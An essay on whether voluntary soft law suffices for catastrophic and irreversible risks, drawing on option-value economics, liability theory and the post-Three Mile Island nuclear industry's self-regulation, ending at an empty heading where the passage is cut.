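# Soft Law and Catastrophic Risk: When Non-Binding Rules Are Not Enough

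## What soft law is and why people defend it

Soft law consists of rules that create expectations about how people or companies should behave but that no court or regulator can directly enforce. It includes codes of conduct, technical standards, government guidance and voluntary pledges. Hard law, or binding rules, consists of statutes, regulations, licences and treaties, which create legal duties and, within a country, usually carry penalties. For example, a speed limit is hard law because police can fine a driver who breaks it. The advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front is soft law. Instructors teach it and most drivers know it, but missing it by half a second is not in itself an offence. An insurer or a judge may well ask about the gap after a crash, however.

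Governments and industries rely heavily on soft law to govern new technologies, and there are serious arguments for it, based largely on experience with the internet, driverless cars and laboratory research. Those arguments may not apply to activities whose failures could be catastrophic, such as running nuclear reactors, altering dangerous pathogens or training the most capable AI models. Whether they do depends a good deal on what one assumes about mistakes.

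### Three ways in which a rule can be hard or soft

A rule's strength depends only partly on whether it is legally binding. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) distinguish three properties. Obligation means the rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision means it states unambiguously what they must do. Delegation means a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

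| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US statute capping emissions of a pollutant | High | High | High |
| The Sherman Act, the US competition statute | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe (1975) | None | Moderate | Low |

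The Vienna Convention was a binding treaty with few specific commitments, and the Montreal Protocol supplied the detail two years later. The Helsinki Final Act was fairly exact but expressly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues also deliberately leave compliance and strictness out of their definition. A non-binding declaration can match a treaty word for word, and whether people obey either is a separate question.

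Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, write that many lawyers distinguish only between binding and non-binding law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal instead count an arrangement as soft if it is weak on any of the three properties. The Vienna Convention is hard law under the first definition and soft under the second. Most writers on technology use something like the first. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Braden Allenby, quoted in American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, define soft law as arrangements that create substantive expectations "that are not directly enforceable". This definition separates the absence of legal force from vagueness, which is a different fault and needs a different remedy. The word "directly" also leaves room for indirect enforcement, which much soft law has.

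### The case for soft law

Defenders of soft law start with its speed. Technologies change faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules for them, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Thierer points out in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (2020) that a US agency typically has to hold hearings, publish a draft for comment and weigh costs against benefits before it can issue a binding rule. A code of conduct requires none of these steps. Marchant notes in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that participants in policy discussions some fifteen years earlier had insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it.

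US regulators have used guidance in place of federal legislation on driverless cars. The Department of Transportation first issued guidance under the Obama administration and kept revising it while two bills to create a national framework stalled in Congress. The third edition, which is voluntary, came out in 2018 and was numbered 3.0, like a software release. The Mercatus Center's *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World* treats that numbering as a sign of how regulators now work. Hagemann, Skees and Thierer conclude in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018) that informal governance has already become the dominant way of governing new technology in the United States, "for better or worse".

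Soft law is quick to write and to change, which makes it easier to experiment. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that several bodies can try different approaches at the same time, and that soft law can address any concern a technology raises, whereas an agency can act only within the powers a legislature gave it. Having several bodies at work does cause some duplication and inconsistency. Shaffer and Pollack add that governments will sometimes promise more in a non-binding text than in a treaty, because they need not worry about enforcement.

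Soft law also crosses borders. A professional standard can apply wherever the profession works, while a statute applies only in the country that passed it and a treaty takes years to negotiate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Soft law*, which summarises an article by Marchant and Allenby (2017), describes treaties as too resource-intensive to be effective for most technologies.

Another reason people defend soft law is the state of the legislatures. Tracy H. Pearl, in the *Dickinson Law Review* (2025), identifies six barriers to effective AI regulation in the United States: technology that outpaces legislation, policymakers with little AI expertise, capture of regulators by industry, political gridlock, outdated institutions, and the complexity of AI. *Governing AI Without Agencies* points to recent Supreme Court decisions under which judges no longer have to defer to an agency's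 reading of its own statute, so companies can more easily challenge new rules. The Federation of American Scientists cites the AI Civil Rights Act as an example of gridlock. Its sponsor introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, and it has stayed in committee. But the same source lists state laws, including California's SB 53 of 2025, so some binding rules exist despite the deadlock in Congress.

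Neither Marchant nor Thierer claims that soft law is ideal. Marchant calls it a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town", and Thierer argues that it should be compared with what would otherwise exist, which in many cases is no governance at all. This is probably the most persuasive part of the defence, but the best available rule can still be too weak for the danger.

### How a soft rule gets its force

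Marchant's best example comes from stem cell research. The top academic journals refuse papers from scientists who cannot show that they followed agreed research standards. Scientists' careers depend on publication, so the journals can enforce these standards without a statute. Marchant suggests that other gatekeepers could do the same for AI: insurers could make a risk management programme a condition of liability cover, funders could attach a code of conduct to their grants, and business partners could require certification.

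Most soft law has no such backing. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and checked each against more than a hundred criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. The more effective approaches had credible indirect enforcement and rules that were seen as legitimate. The database covers AI programmes of every sort, so it provides little evidence about those aimed at the gravest risks.

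The stem cell case has two limits that matter for larger dangers. Journals have power only over people who want to publish, and a company that earns its money from a product doesn't need to. Journals also refuse papers only after the experiment is over, which deters other scientists but cannot stop the work already done. Marchant concedes that, more generally, guidelines work better when every company has its own reason to follow them, such as making products compatible, and are harder to sustain when they cut into profits. The usual result, according to Marchant, is that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not.

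### The premise about mistakes

Soft law can be revised quickly, but this helps only if people learn what to revise and their mistakes do little harm in the meantime. The case for soft law therefore assumes that both conditions hold, and its defenders come close to saying so. *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation* and the chapter that follows it in *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (Thierer 2020) argue that most questions about a technology's dangers "can only be answered through real-world, trial-and-error experiences". The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, a summary of the two chapters, gives the same reason for distrusting precaution (restrictions imposed before anyone has proved harm), namely that most ethical problems come to light only once people use the technology. Thierer accordingly combines soft law with remedies that apply after harm has occurred, such as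 product liability suits, insurance and consumer protection agencies.

Suppose a driverless car misreads a junction and kills a pedestrian. Investigators find the fault, the manufacturer recalls the fleet, the family sues and wins damages, insurers raise their premiums, and the transport department rewrites its guidance. The death can't be undone, but the manufacturer, court, insurers and department all survive the accident, and their responses make other pedestrians safer.

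This kind of correction works only if somebody notices the mistake in time, society survives it, and the change comes while it can still help. All three conditions usually hold for websites, drones and health apps, so the defence of soft law is strong there.

### The exception that Thierer grants

Thierer, one of soft law's most committed advocates, accepts that the premise can fail. In a section of the book headed "When Soft Law Isn't Enough", he discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we cannot rely on trial and error for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, because they leave "no opportunity to learn from errors". Thierer agrees: "We need some prior restraints on technological innovation in such instances." The models he offers are binding, notably the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on chemical weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 on nuclear weapons.

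Thierer attaches conditions to this concession, saying that precaution is most justifiable when the alleged harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". The "or" leaves open whether one of these is enough. If it is, a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe qualifies. If the conditions are cumulative, a danger without precedent will tend to fall short, because nobody can show that something is highly probable when it has never happened. Thierer also puts the burden of proof on those who want to slow a technology down, which favours the stricter reading.

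Thierer then warns against calling every risk existential. The main example is a 2016 speech in which Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, moved from weapons of mass destruction to artificial intelligence, 3D printing and synthetic biology as though the dangers were comparable. Thierer argues that such exaggeration dulls people to the few risks that deserve alarm and invites sweeping controls on useful technologies. Those controls may also not work. Chemical and nuclear weapons may have stayed rare because they are expensive and difficult to make, with treaties deserving less credit. Rogue states ignore agreements, and many technologies have harmful and beneficial uses that no rule separates cleanly. Thierer raised such doubts about global controls on AI in 2023.

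The warning about inflation is fair, but it concerns how many risks are exceptional and gives no reason to think soft law is enough for those that are. Pearl's article shows how easily the two questions can be confused. It names existential threats from AI systems that evade human control, yet it still recommends a soft-law body, an International Council on AI Risk, chiefly because US regulation is unlikely to arrive soon. Marchant expected in 2019 that comprehensive AI regulation would come, if at all, after a disaster, and would then be drastic and badly matched to the problem. If that forecast is right, hard law would also act only after the harm is done, and would fail in the same cases.

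### Size, irreversibility and concentration

"Existential" bundles together features that can occur separately and that damage the premise in different places.

A catastrophic harm is one so large that those who cause it could not pay for it and society could not easily absorb it. The remedies that back up soft law work less well against harms this large. A company can lose no more than it owns, so once a possible harm exceeds its assets, the threat of a lawsuit does not grow with the size of the harm.

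A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if repair would cost so much or take so long that it would be pointless. Such a harm need not be large. Demolishing a medieval chapel, for example, is irreversible but not catastrophic. Because irreversible harm can't be repaired later, economists attach an option value to waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

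Concentration means that a few developers control the technology. It makes no single accident worse, and it can raise the chance that every developer keeps a voluntary code. Suppose that any one firm could cause a disaster alone, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the code, independently of the rest. With ten firms, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, and with three firms it is 73 per cent. But the firms' choices may not be independent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes leading AI laboratories as writing their own commitments, defining the risks, choosing the tests and revising the terms unilaterally, and it argues that when one of them weakens its standards, the others come under market pressure to follow. A few closely matched rivals may well all make the same choice about whether to keep a code.

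*Signals in the Noise* (2026) presents a recent version of the objection that soft law depends on voluntary compliance and has no structure for enforcing a halt before harm occurs.

1. Soft law governs a technology well when people notice mistakes in time, survive them and correct them.
2. A catastrophic harm exceeds what those responsible could pay and what society could easily absorb, so liability neither deters it fully nor makes it good.
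3. An irreversible harm stays done whatever anyone learns from it.
4. Where a few developers control a technology, one defection can unravel a voluntary scheme, and outsiders depend on the developers for news of a mistake.
5. Where these features occur, and above all where they occur together, a rule has to prevent the harm the first time.
6. A soft rule can do so reliably only with a backstop, meaning a binding power, such as withdrawal of a licence, that somebody can use if the voluntary scheme fails.
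7. Binding rules can supply such a power in practice, without coming too late or driving the activity elsewhere.
8. In these cases, therefore, soft law alone is not enough, and binding rules should stand behind it or replace it.

Most of the dispute is over steps 6 and 7. A defender of soft law can challenge step 6 by pointing to the stem cell journals, which hold scientists to a standard without any legal power, and asking whether some private gatekeeper might do the same elsewhere. Shaffer and Pollack offer a reply based on the behaviour of states, which tend to choose hard law where opportunism is likely and would be damaging. Step 7 faces serious objections from Thierer's rogue states and Marchant's badly matched emergency statute. But if step 7 fails, no available rule, including soft law, is adequate, and the dispute moves to whether the activity should go ahead at all.

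## How irreversibility, scale and concentration change the argument

The fifth step of that argument, that a rule must sometimes prevent harm the first time, is a claim about the value of waiting. A company that holds back a useful product for a year loses a year's sales, and its customers lose a year's use. The claim therefore needs an account of when the delay is worth it, and economists have had one since the 1970s.

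### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will later value it in its natural state. An owner who preserves the land can still build next year if people turn out not to care, but nobody can bring the wilderness back after it has been built on. Better information is therefore useful only to an owner who has not yet built, and this gives preservation a value beyond that of another year of wilderness. This is the option value mentioned earlier, which economists also call quasi-option value. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even an owner who cares only about average results should sometimes wait.

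The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the idea into two principles for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, published in the Cornell Law Review in 2006. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should be ready to pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special care over worst cases, because people tend to neglect improbable disasters, politicians put off precautions whose benefits will arrive after they have left office, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities.

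Sunstein put limits on both principles. Precautions also cause irreversible losses: a factory cannot get back the money it spent on filters, and patients die while a regulator holds back a drug that would have saved them. Keeping an option open justifies only a limited sacrifice. And a regulator who always picks the policy with the least bad worst case may give up very large everyday benefits to avoid a remote danger. So neither principle is enough to decide a case without comparing the losses on each side.

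### A worked example

Suppose a company has a technology that has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and, if safe, will earn 10 a year for two years. The company can launch now, or it can spend a year on a test that shows for certain whether the technology is dangerous. If it launches now and the technology is safe, it earns 20. If it waits, it earns 10 from a safe technology and drops a dangerous one, earning nothing and harming nobody. The example assumes that the company's earnings equal the gain to society and that money next year is worth as much as money this year.

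Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. Launching is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1L, or 18 − 0.1L, where L is the loss if the technology is dangerous.

If a danger does 40 units of damage in its first year and the company then notices and stops it, launching is worth 14. That is more than waiting is worth, so the right policy is to launch and correct mistakes afterwards, even though people get hurt one time in ten. If nobody can stop the damage and it continues at 40 units a year for ten years, the loss is 400 and launching is worth −22. Launching and waiting are worth the same when the loss is 90.

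Irreversibility matters in this example because it raises the loss from 40 to 400. An irreversible loss that stays at 40, like that of the demolished chapel, does not justify the delay. A loss of 400 does, whether it occurs in a single afternoon or over ten years.

In practice nobody would know that the chance of danger was 10 per cent, but the decision may not require an exact figure. Waiting gives up a year's earnings if the technology is safe and avoids the loss if it is dangerous. With a loss of 400, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above 10 in 410, or about 2.4 per cent. Two experts who put the chance at 5 and 50 per cent can therefore agree to wait. A third who puts it at 1 per cent should want to launch, even after counting the value of being able to wait, because launching is then worth 15.8 and waiting 9.9.

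The quality of the test also matters. If it misses one dangerous technology in four, then waiting and launching whatever passes is worth 9 − 10 = −1, slightly worse than never launching. With these numbers, a test must catch at least 78 per cent of dangerous technologies to be worth waiting for.

Thierer's view that most questions about a technology's dangers can be answered only by using it amounts to saying that there is no test. Waiting a year would then lose a year's earnings without anyone learning anything, so the choice is between launching now and never launching. Launching now is better as long as the loss is below 180.

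| Loss if dangerous | Value of launching now | Value of waiting for a test | Best choice if a test exists | Best choice if only launching yields information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 9 | Launch | Launch |
| 120 | 6 | 9 | Wait | Launch |
| 400 | −22 | 9 | Wait | Never launch |

Thierer's premise defeats the case for delay in the middle row but supports it in the bottom row, where people can learn about the technology only by risking a loss of 400 and so should leave it alone. A moratorium without research is a poor choice because the 9 in the third column comes entirely from the test.

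A company can often avoid abandoning a risky technology by launching it on a small scale first. If it runs the technology for a year at a tenth of full size, and earnings and damage shrink in proportion, the trial earns 1 if the technology is safe and risks a loss of 40 if it is not. The full launch follows a year later if all goes well. This plan is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 40, or 5.9, which is much better than abandoning the idea. A company can test driverless cars this way, one city at a time. It cannot do the same with an organism that reproduces in the wild, because a small release may do as much damage as a large one, which would make the trial worth about −30.

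### A promise by a company that cannot pay

The example has so far assumed that the company bears the whole loss. If it owns only 20, it can ignore any loss beyond that, so launching is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20, or 16, to it, while waiting is still worth 9. Its managers may understand the danger and still want to launch, even though launching costs society 22 on average. The difference of 38 between the company's gain and society's loss comes from the one-in-ten chance of a further 380 in damage for which the victims will not be compensated.

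Suppose the company has publicly promised to wait for the test. Keeping the promise costs it 7, so unless its managers are willing to keep their word at a loss, the company must face a sanction worth more than 7 for breaking it. Precaution does not have to mean binding law, because others can impose this sanction. The stem cell journals described earlier can hurt a scientist far more than many fines would, and a large customer can do the same to a company by cancelling an order.

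The company does have to expect the sanction to be imposed. If outsiders would notice only one broken promise in four, the sanction has to be worth more than 28, which is more than the company owns. No fine can then be large enough, so the threat has to take another form, such as a prison sentence for the managers or a power to stop the launch. A company with assets above 90 would wait even without a promise, though it could not pay for a loss of 400 either.

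The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between letting victims sue and regulating safety in advance: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay in full, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits work well when companies understand the risk better than officials do, but badly when companies cannot pay or victims cannot trace the harm to its source. In the working-paper version (Shavell 1983), he concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

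A companion paper states the problem exactly. In the model of Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Because the company can't lose more than its assets, a company worth 100 million takes the same care whether its plant could cause 200 million or 200 billion in damage. The best level of care for society would instead minimise x + p(x) × h.

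Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars and a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The utility may build a plant that it should not build, and may then spend too little on running it safely. The incentive to underspend on safety is weaker where companies are liable only for negligence, because a company can then escape liability altogether by taking proper care. This helps in industries with settled safety practices, but for a new technology, a court may have little basis for deciding what proper care was.

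Shavell also found a problem with each possible remedy. The government could make companies buy insurance, as some proposals for AI liability would. In the worked example, a fair premium for full cover would be 40, more than twice what the launch earns on average, so the company would wait for the test. But if insurers can't see how carefully a company behaves, full cover makes it less careful, since its own assets are no longer at stake. A minimum asset requirement keeps out small firms that could have paid for the average harm they cause, though not for the worst. Safety regulation avoids the problem of assets because a company has to comply before it can operate. But its effectiveness is limited by what the regulator knows, and a company that has complied pays nothing for the risk that remains, so there may still be too much of the activity.

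Shavell found that regulation and liability work best together for most risks. The best regulatory standard is then somewhat lower than it would be without liability, because the fear of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to exceed it. But when companies' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, no company does more than the regulator requires, and liability adds nothing. This is a problem for Thierer, who relies on liability to back up soft law.

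### Timing and force

Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, separates two decisions that arguments about precaution often confuse, when to act and how strictly. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applegate treats this as mainly a rule about timing, which allows regulators to act before they have resolved the uncertainty. None of the texts that Applegate examined contains the absolute demand for bans that critics often attribute to the principle, and the permitted responses vary with the severity of the threat and the cost of preventing it. Precaution also does not need a binding text. Arie Trouwborst, whose survey Applegate cites, found references to the principle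 in 53 binding international instruments and 45 non-binding ones.

Timing and force give four combinations.

| | Soft | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | A company promises to finish a safety test before it launches | A regulator forbids a reactor to operate without a licence |
| After the event | A journal rejects a paper because the experiment broke research standards | A court orders a negligent manufacturer to pay damages |

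Irreversibility is a reason to act before harm occurs (the top row of the table) rather than afterwards (the bottom row), but it is not in itself a reason to make rules binding (moving from left to right). How much force a rule needs depends on whether the people it addresses would gain by breaking it. A mountain guide tells climbers to rope up before they cross a glacier because a fall may kill them, but the advice hardly needs a statute behind it, since the climbers are the ones who would fall. The harm from parking in a bus lane ends when the car moves, so the authorities can safely deal with it afterwards, but drivers gain from parking there and will go on doing so until somebody fines them.

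Many voluntary schemes hold together because members punish the first one to cheat, which deters the others. If the first breach would cause irreversible damage, the threat of punishment has to prevent that breach, because punishing it afterwards cannot undo the harm.

Acting before harm occurs also costs more. Shavell points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a court examines a company's conduct only if harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong. For common and modest harms, this is a good reason to wait and sue. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how environmental law has also generally acted after the fact: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and the controls came later. The article counts this as a success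 only if nature is forgiving, with no sudden collapses or irreversible changes.

This suggests a narrower version of step 6 in the argument. A soft rule against an irreversible harm needs a sanction that outweighs the gain from breaking the rule, and the threat of that sanction has to deter people before the harm occurs. A binding power is the most obvious source of such a sanction, but a private gatekeeper could also serve if it controlled something a company needs before it can launch, such as insurance cover or a component with a single supplier. The stem cell journals could not do this, because they control publication, which comes after the research is done.

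### Few companies

Concentration can make a binding rule easier to write and enforce. *Social Control of Technological Risks* starts from a dilemma described by the British writer David Collingridge: nobody knows enough about a new technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time the effects are plain, businesses and users depend on the technology and resist control. The article nevertheless counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the risks that governments have managed well. Its reasons include that engineers can build in several layers of protection, and that the danger lies in a fairly small number of facilities, or in highly standardised aircraft, run by technically competent organisations. Inspectors therefore know where to go, and lessons learned at one site can be applied at the others.

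Shavell's model provides a further reason. In it, the regulator cannot tell which companies are more dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the riskier ones. The more alike the companies are, the smaller this error is and the better regulation does compared with lawsuits. Three or four companies that build similar things in similar ways would suit a single standard. A rule for them can also leave everyone else alone, which answers part of Thierer's worry about sweeping controls on useful technologies.

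But the few companies that build a technology may be the only ones that understand it. A regulator of three companies has few records to compare and depends on those companies for most of what it knows, whereas a restaurant regulator can compare thousands of kitchens and hire from any of them. Experience also helps little with rare disasters. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that most people and institutions that work with such systems will never see a severe failure.

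The reward for breaking a promise can also be larger when there are few competitors. In a version of the worked example with three companies, each has assets of 20 and has promised to wait. Each will earn 10 a year if all three sell. If only one breaks its promise, it has the whole market for a year and earns 30 that year. Launching is then worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20, or 34, against 9 for waiting. The sanction has to exceed 25, up from 7, and again no fine could be enough, because the company owns only 20. Such a company is a free rider, because it profits from the others' restraint without practising any. A company that expects its rivals to cheat also has a reason to launch, since it would lose money by waiting and prevent nothing.

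However, if an accident at one company would lead the public or the government to shut down all of them, each has a reason to watch the others, as American nuclear operators came to do. This incentive depends heavily on whether the companies believe that a rival's disaster would ruin them too or only remove a competitor.

### Binding rules can lock in mistakes

Defenders of soft law reply that binding rules are also hard to reverse. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that political agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability to revision, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests they should change. A law that makes companies wait for a test may still delay them long after the test has stopped being useful.

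Lock-in is a strong objection to binding rules for moderate dangers but a weak one for the gravest, as the worked example illustrates. Suppose the rule might stay in force even after the test has shown the technology to be safe. If the possible loss is 120, launching now is worth 6, and waiting is worth 9 if the rule is lifted on time. A one-in-three chance that it isn't lowers the value of waiting to 6, and any higher chance makes launching the better choice. If the possible loss is 400, society would be better off waiting even if the rule were never lifted, because it would get 0 instead of an expected −22 from launching.

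That conclusion depends on the benefits being modest. If the technology is a medicine worth 100 a year to society, launching is worth 140, even with a possible loss of 400, and waiting is worth 90. People who expect enormous benefits from a technology can accept Arrow and Fisher's argument and still oppose delay, because they disagree with more cautious people about how much is lost by waiting.

The technology can also become hard to withdraw, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. If a government relies on guidance while millions of people come to depend on a product, recalling the product may be harder than repealing a statute would have been. A mistaken statute and a mistaken reliance on guidance can both have lasting effects, and it is not obvious in general which last longer.

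One response is to apply the logic of option value to the rules themselves by making them easy to change. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default for new technologies, with periodic reviews and regular updates as evidence comes in. It draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself a kind of technology, with its own benefits and risks. The Regulatory Review recommends that regulators gather evidence throughout the life of a rule and get better at learning from it. Soft law can be revised quickly, but so can a binding rule if the legislature gives it an expiry date or lets an agency change the technical details while the duty itself stays in the statute.

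But adaptive rules, like soft law, depend on experience, so they share its weakness when the first serious experience is the disaster. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* treats extreme risks separately for this reason, recommending that regulators first specify the extreme outcomes and then use scenarios to plan for them before any occurs. It also warns that companies may get around a rule or provoke a backlash against it, so governments should prepare to cope with harm as well as to prevent it. Rules that are easy to tighten are also easy to loosen, and when only a few companies are regulated, they will know whom to lobby for looser rules. For the gravest dangers, it may be better to make a rule's details easy to adjust but the rule itself hard to lift until an outsider is satisfied that the test has been passed.

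Even an adaptive regulator has to decide whether a remote danger justifies a rule. Regulators in the United States usually use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's expected costs and benefits in numbers. Some economists think this method doesn't work for disasters that have never happened. John Kay and Mervyn King argue that putting probabilities on catastrophic pandemics or "our subjection to robots" misleads people. On this view, regulators should instead follow a precautionary principle and act against extreme threats without waiting for numerical estimates.

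In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) defends, with reservations, the use of numerical probabilities for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. The essay borrows Milton Friedman's point that people who refuse to state a probability still act as though they had one. Someone who says nobody can know the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow, and then takes the subway to work, has treated the chance as negligible. Regulators are in the same position, because doing nothing is also a decision. In the essay's worked example, an official who allows a launch with a possible loss of 400 has in effect judged the danger to be less likely than 2.4 per cent, and the public might reasonably ask why.

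For a danger without precedent, there may be no good evidence to distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance, and the right decision can depend on which it is. Phillips-Robins accepts much of this. Where a result rests on a tiny probability multiplied by a vast loss, the essay advises agencies to justify the decision in words as well as numbers. It also finds that government more commonly neglects such risks. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, and in 2022 there was no public regulatory assessment of the costs and benefits of pandemic mitigation or of controls on hostile AI. Thierer fears that officials will exaggerate remote risks. They may do so in speeches, but these examples suggest that agencies more often ignore such risks in their formal analysis.

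To correct the neglect, Phillips-Robins proposes changing the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis and adopting principles that would encourage agencies to look for catastrophic risks in their own fields. Because those principles would be non-binding, the essay also includes a draft executive order that would require each relevant agency to report on such risks every year.

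## American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A bad enough reactor accident would cost more than any utility could pay, so nuclear power is an obvious candidate for binding rules. It is also the industry where voluntary rules have had their best-known success.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from one of its two reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, so little radiation escaped. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same fault eighteen months earlier and closed off the leak in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

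Within weeks of the accident, the heads of America's nuclear utilities were planning an organisation through which they could inspect one another's plants. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO is a private body that can't fine a utility or close a plant. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

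### Why utilities agreed to inspect one another

INPO's first chairman, William Lee, explained its purpose to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, in March 1980. According to the meeting transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (NRC, 1980), Lee said that utilities had learned they were wrong to equate safety with complying with regulations. They also now understood their "interdependence". Another accident at one plant might turn the public and the government against all of them, however well the others were run. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed study of INPO, takes its title from this predicament.

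When a company cannot pay for the harm it does, pressure from other companies can partly make up for the weakness of liability if an accident at one would hurt them all. Suppose that fifty companies each own plants worth $2 billion in total, and that an accident at any one company would close the plants of the rest. A careless company can lose only its own $2 billion, but the other forty-nine could lose $98 billion between them, so they have much more reason to make it careful than it has itself. That sum excludes harm to the public, so even they may demand less safety than society would want.

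The utilities also had little to gain by cheating. Most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so a company that spent less on safety could not use the savings to win its neighbours' customers. Lee reminded the commissioners that President Carter had urged those regulators to let utilities recover their safety spending promptly.

### How INPO applies pressure

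INPO started with a budget of $11 million. Its first president, Dennis Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. INPO's main work is inspecting plants. A team watches people operate and maintain the plant, and examines its training, radiation protection, emergency plans and management. Wilkinson wanted each team to include somebody on loan from another utility, who would return having seen good and bad practices at many plants.

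The team then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in a private meeting. INPO also gives each plant an overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It does not publish the findings or the ratings, partly so that plant staff will speak openly about their mistakes. But this also means that people who live near a badly rated plant do not learn of its rating.

INPO planned its first workshop for chief executives in May 1980, and at later annual meetings its president showed them how their plants compared. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among peers whose own businesses were at risk from that plant. Rees calls this kind of control "communitarian regulation".

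The ratings have some financial consequences through insurance. When an accident shuts down a reactor, its owner must buy electricity elsewhere, and the utilities had set up their own insurer to cover that cost. Lee told the NRC that INPO would certify which companies were eligible for coverage. Camacho reports that insurers still refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

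The NRC relies on INPO too. Scott Morris, a former NRC official whom Camacho interviewed, said the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over operator and maintenance training to INPO. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, described INPO's inspections as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

### The record since 1979

US reactors have become much more reliable. Their capacity factor, the electricity they produced as a percentage of what they could have generated at constant full power, rose from 56 per cent in 1980 to 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to federal energy statistics. The yearly average of emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, has been about half as high since 2020 as it was from 2000 to 2004, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's staff. The number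 of events that could have led towards a damaged core fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Camacho cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every utility joined, so there are no American non-members to compare with. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points to another cause, the additional regulations and stricter enforcement that followed the accident. The capacity factor rose twice as fast in the 1990s as in the 1980s, but during the 1990s some poorly performing plants also closed, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and large companies began buying reactors from small companies. King attributes much of the recent fall in serious inspection findings to better equipment.

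These figures also describe common and fairly minor events, whereas the case for binding rules rests on rare catastrophes. The United States has had no reactor accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO began, a period of roughly 4,500 reactor-years (about 100 reactors over some 45 years). If serious accidents happened on average once every 4,500 reactor-years, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none in that period. The record is good evidence that reactors are safer than they were in 1979, but it can't rule out an average of one serious accident in the country every 45 years or so.

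### Peach Bottom

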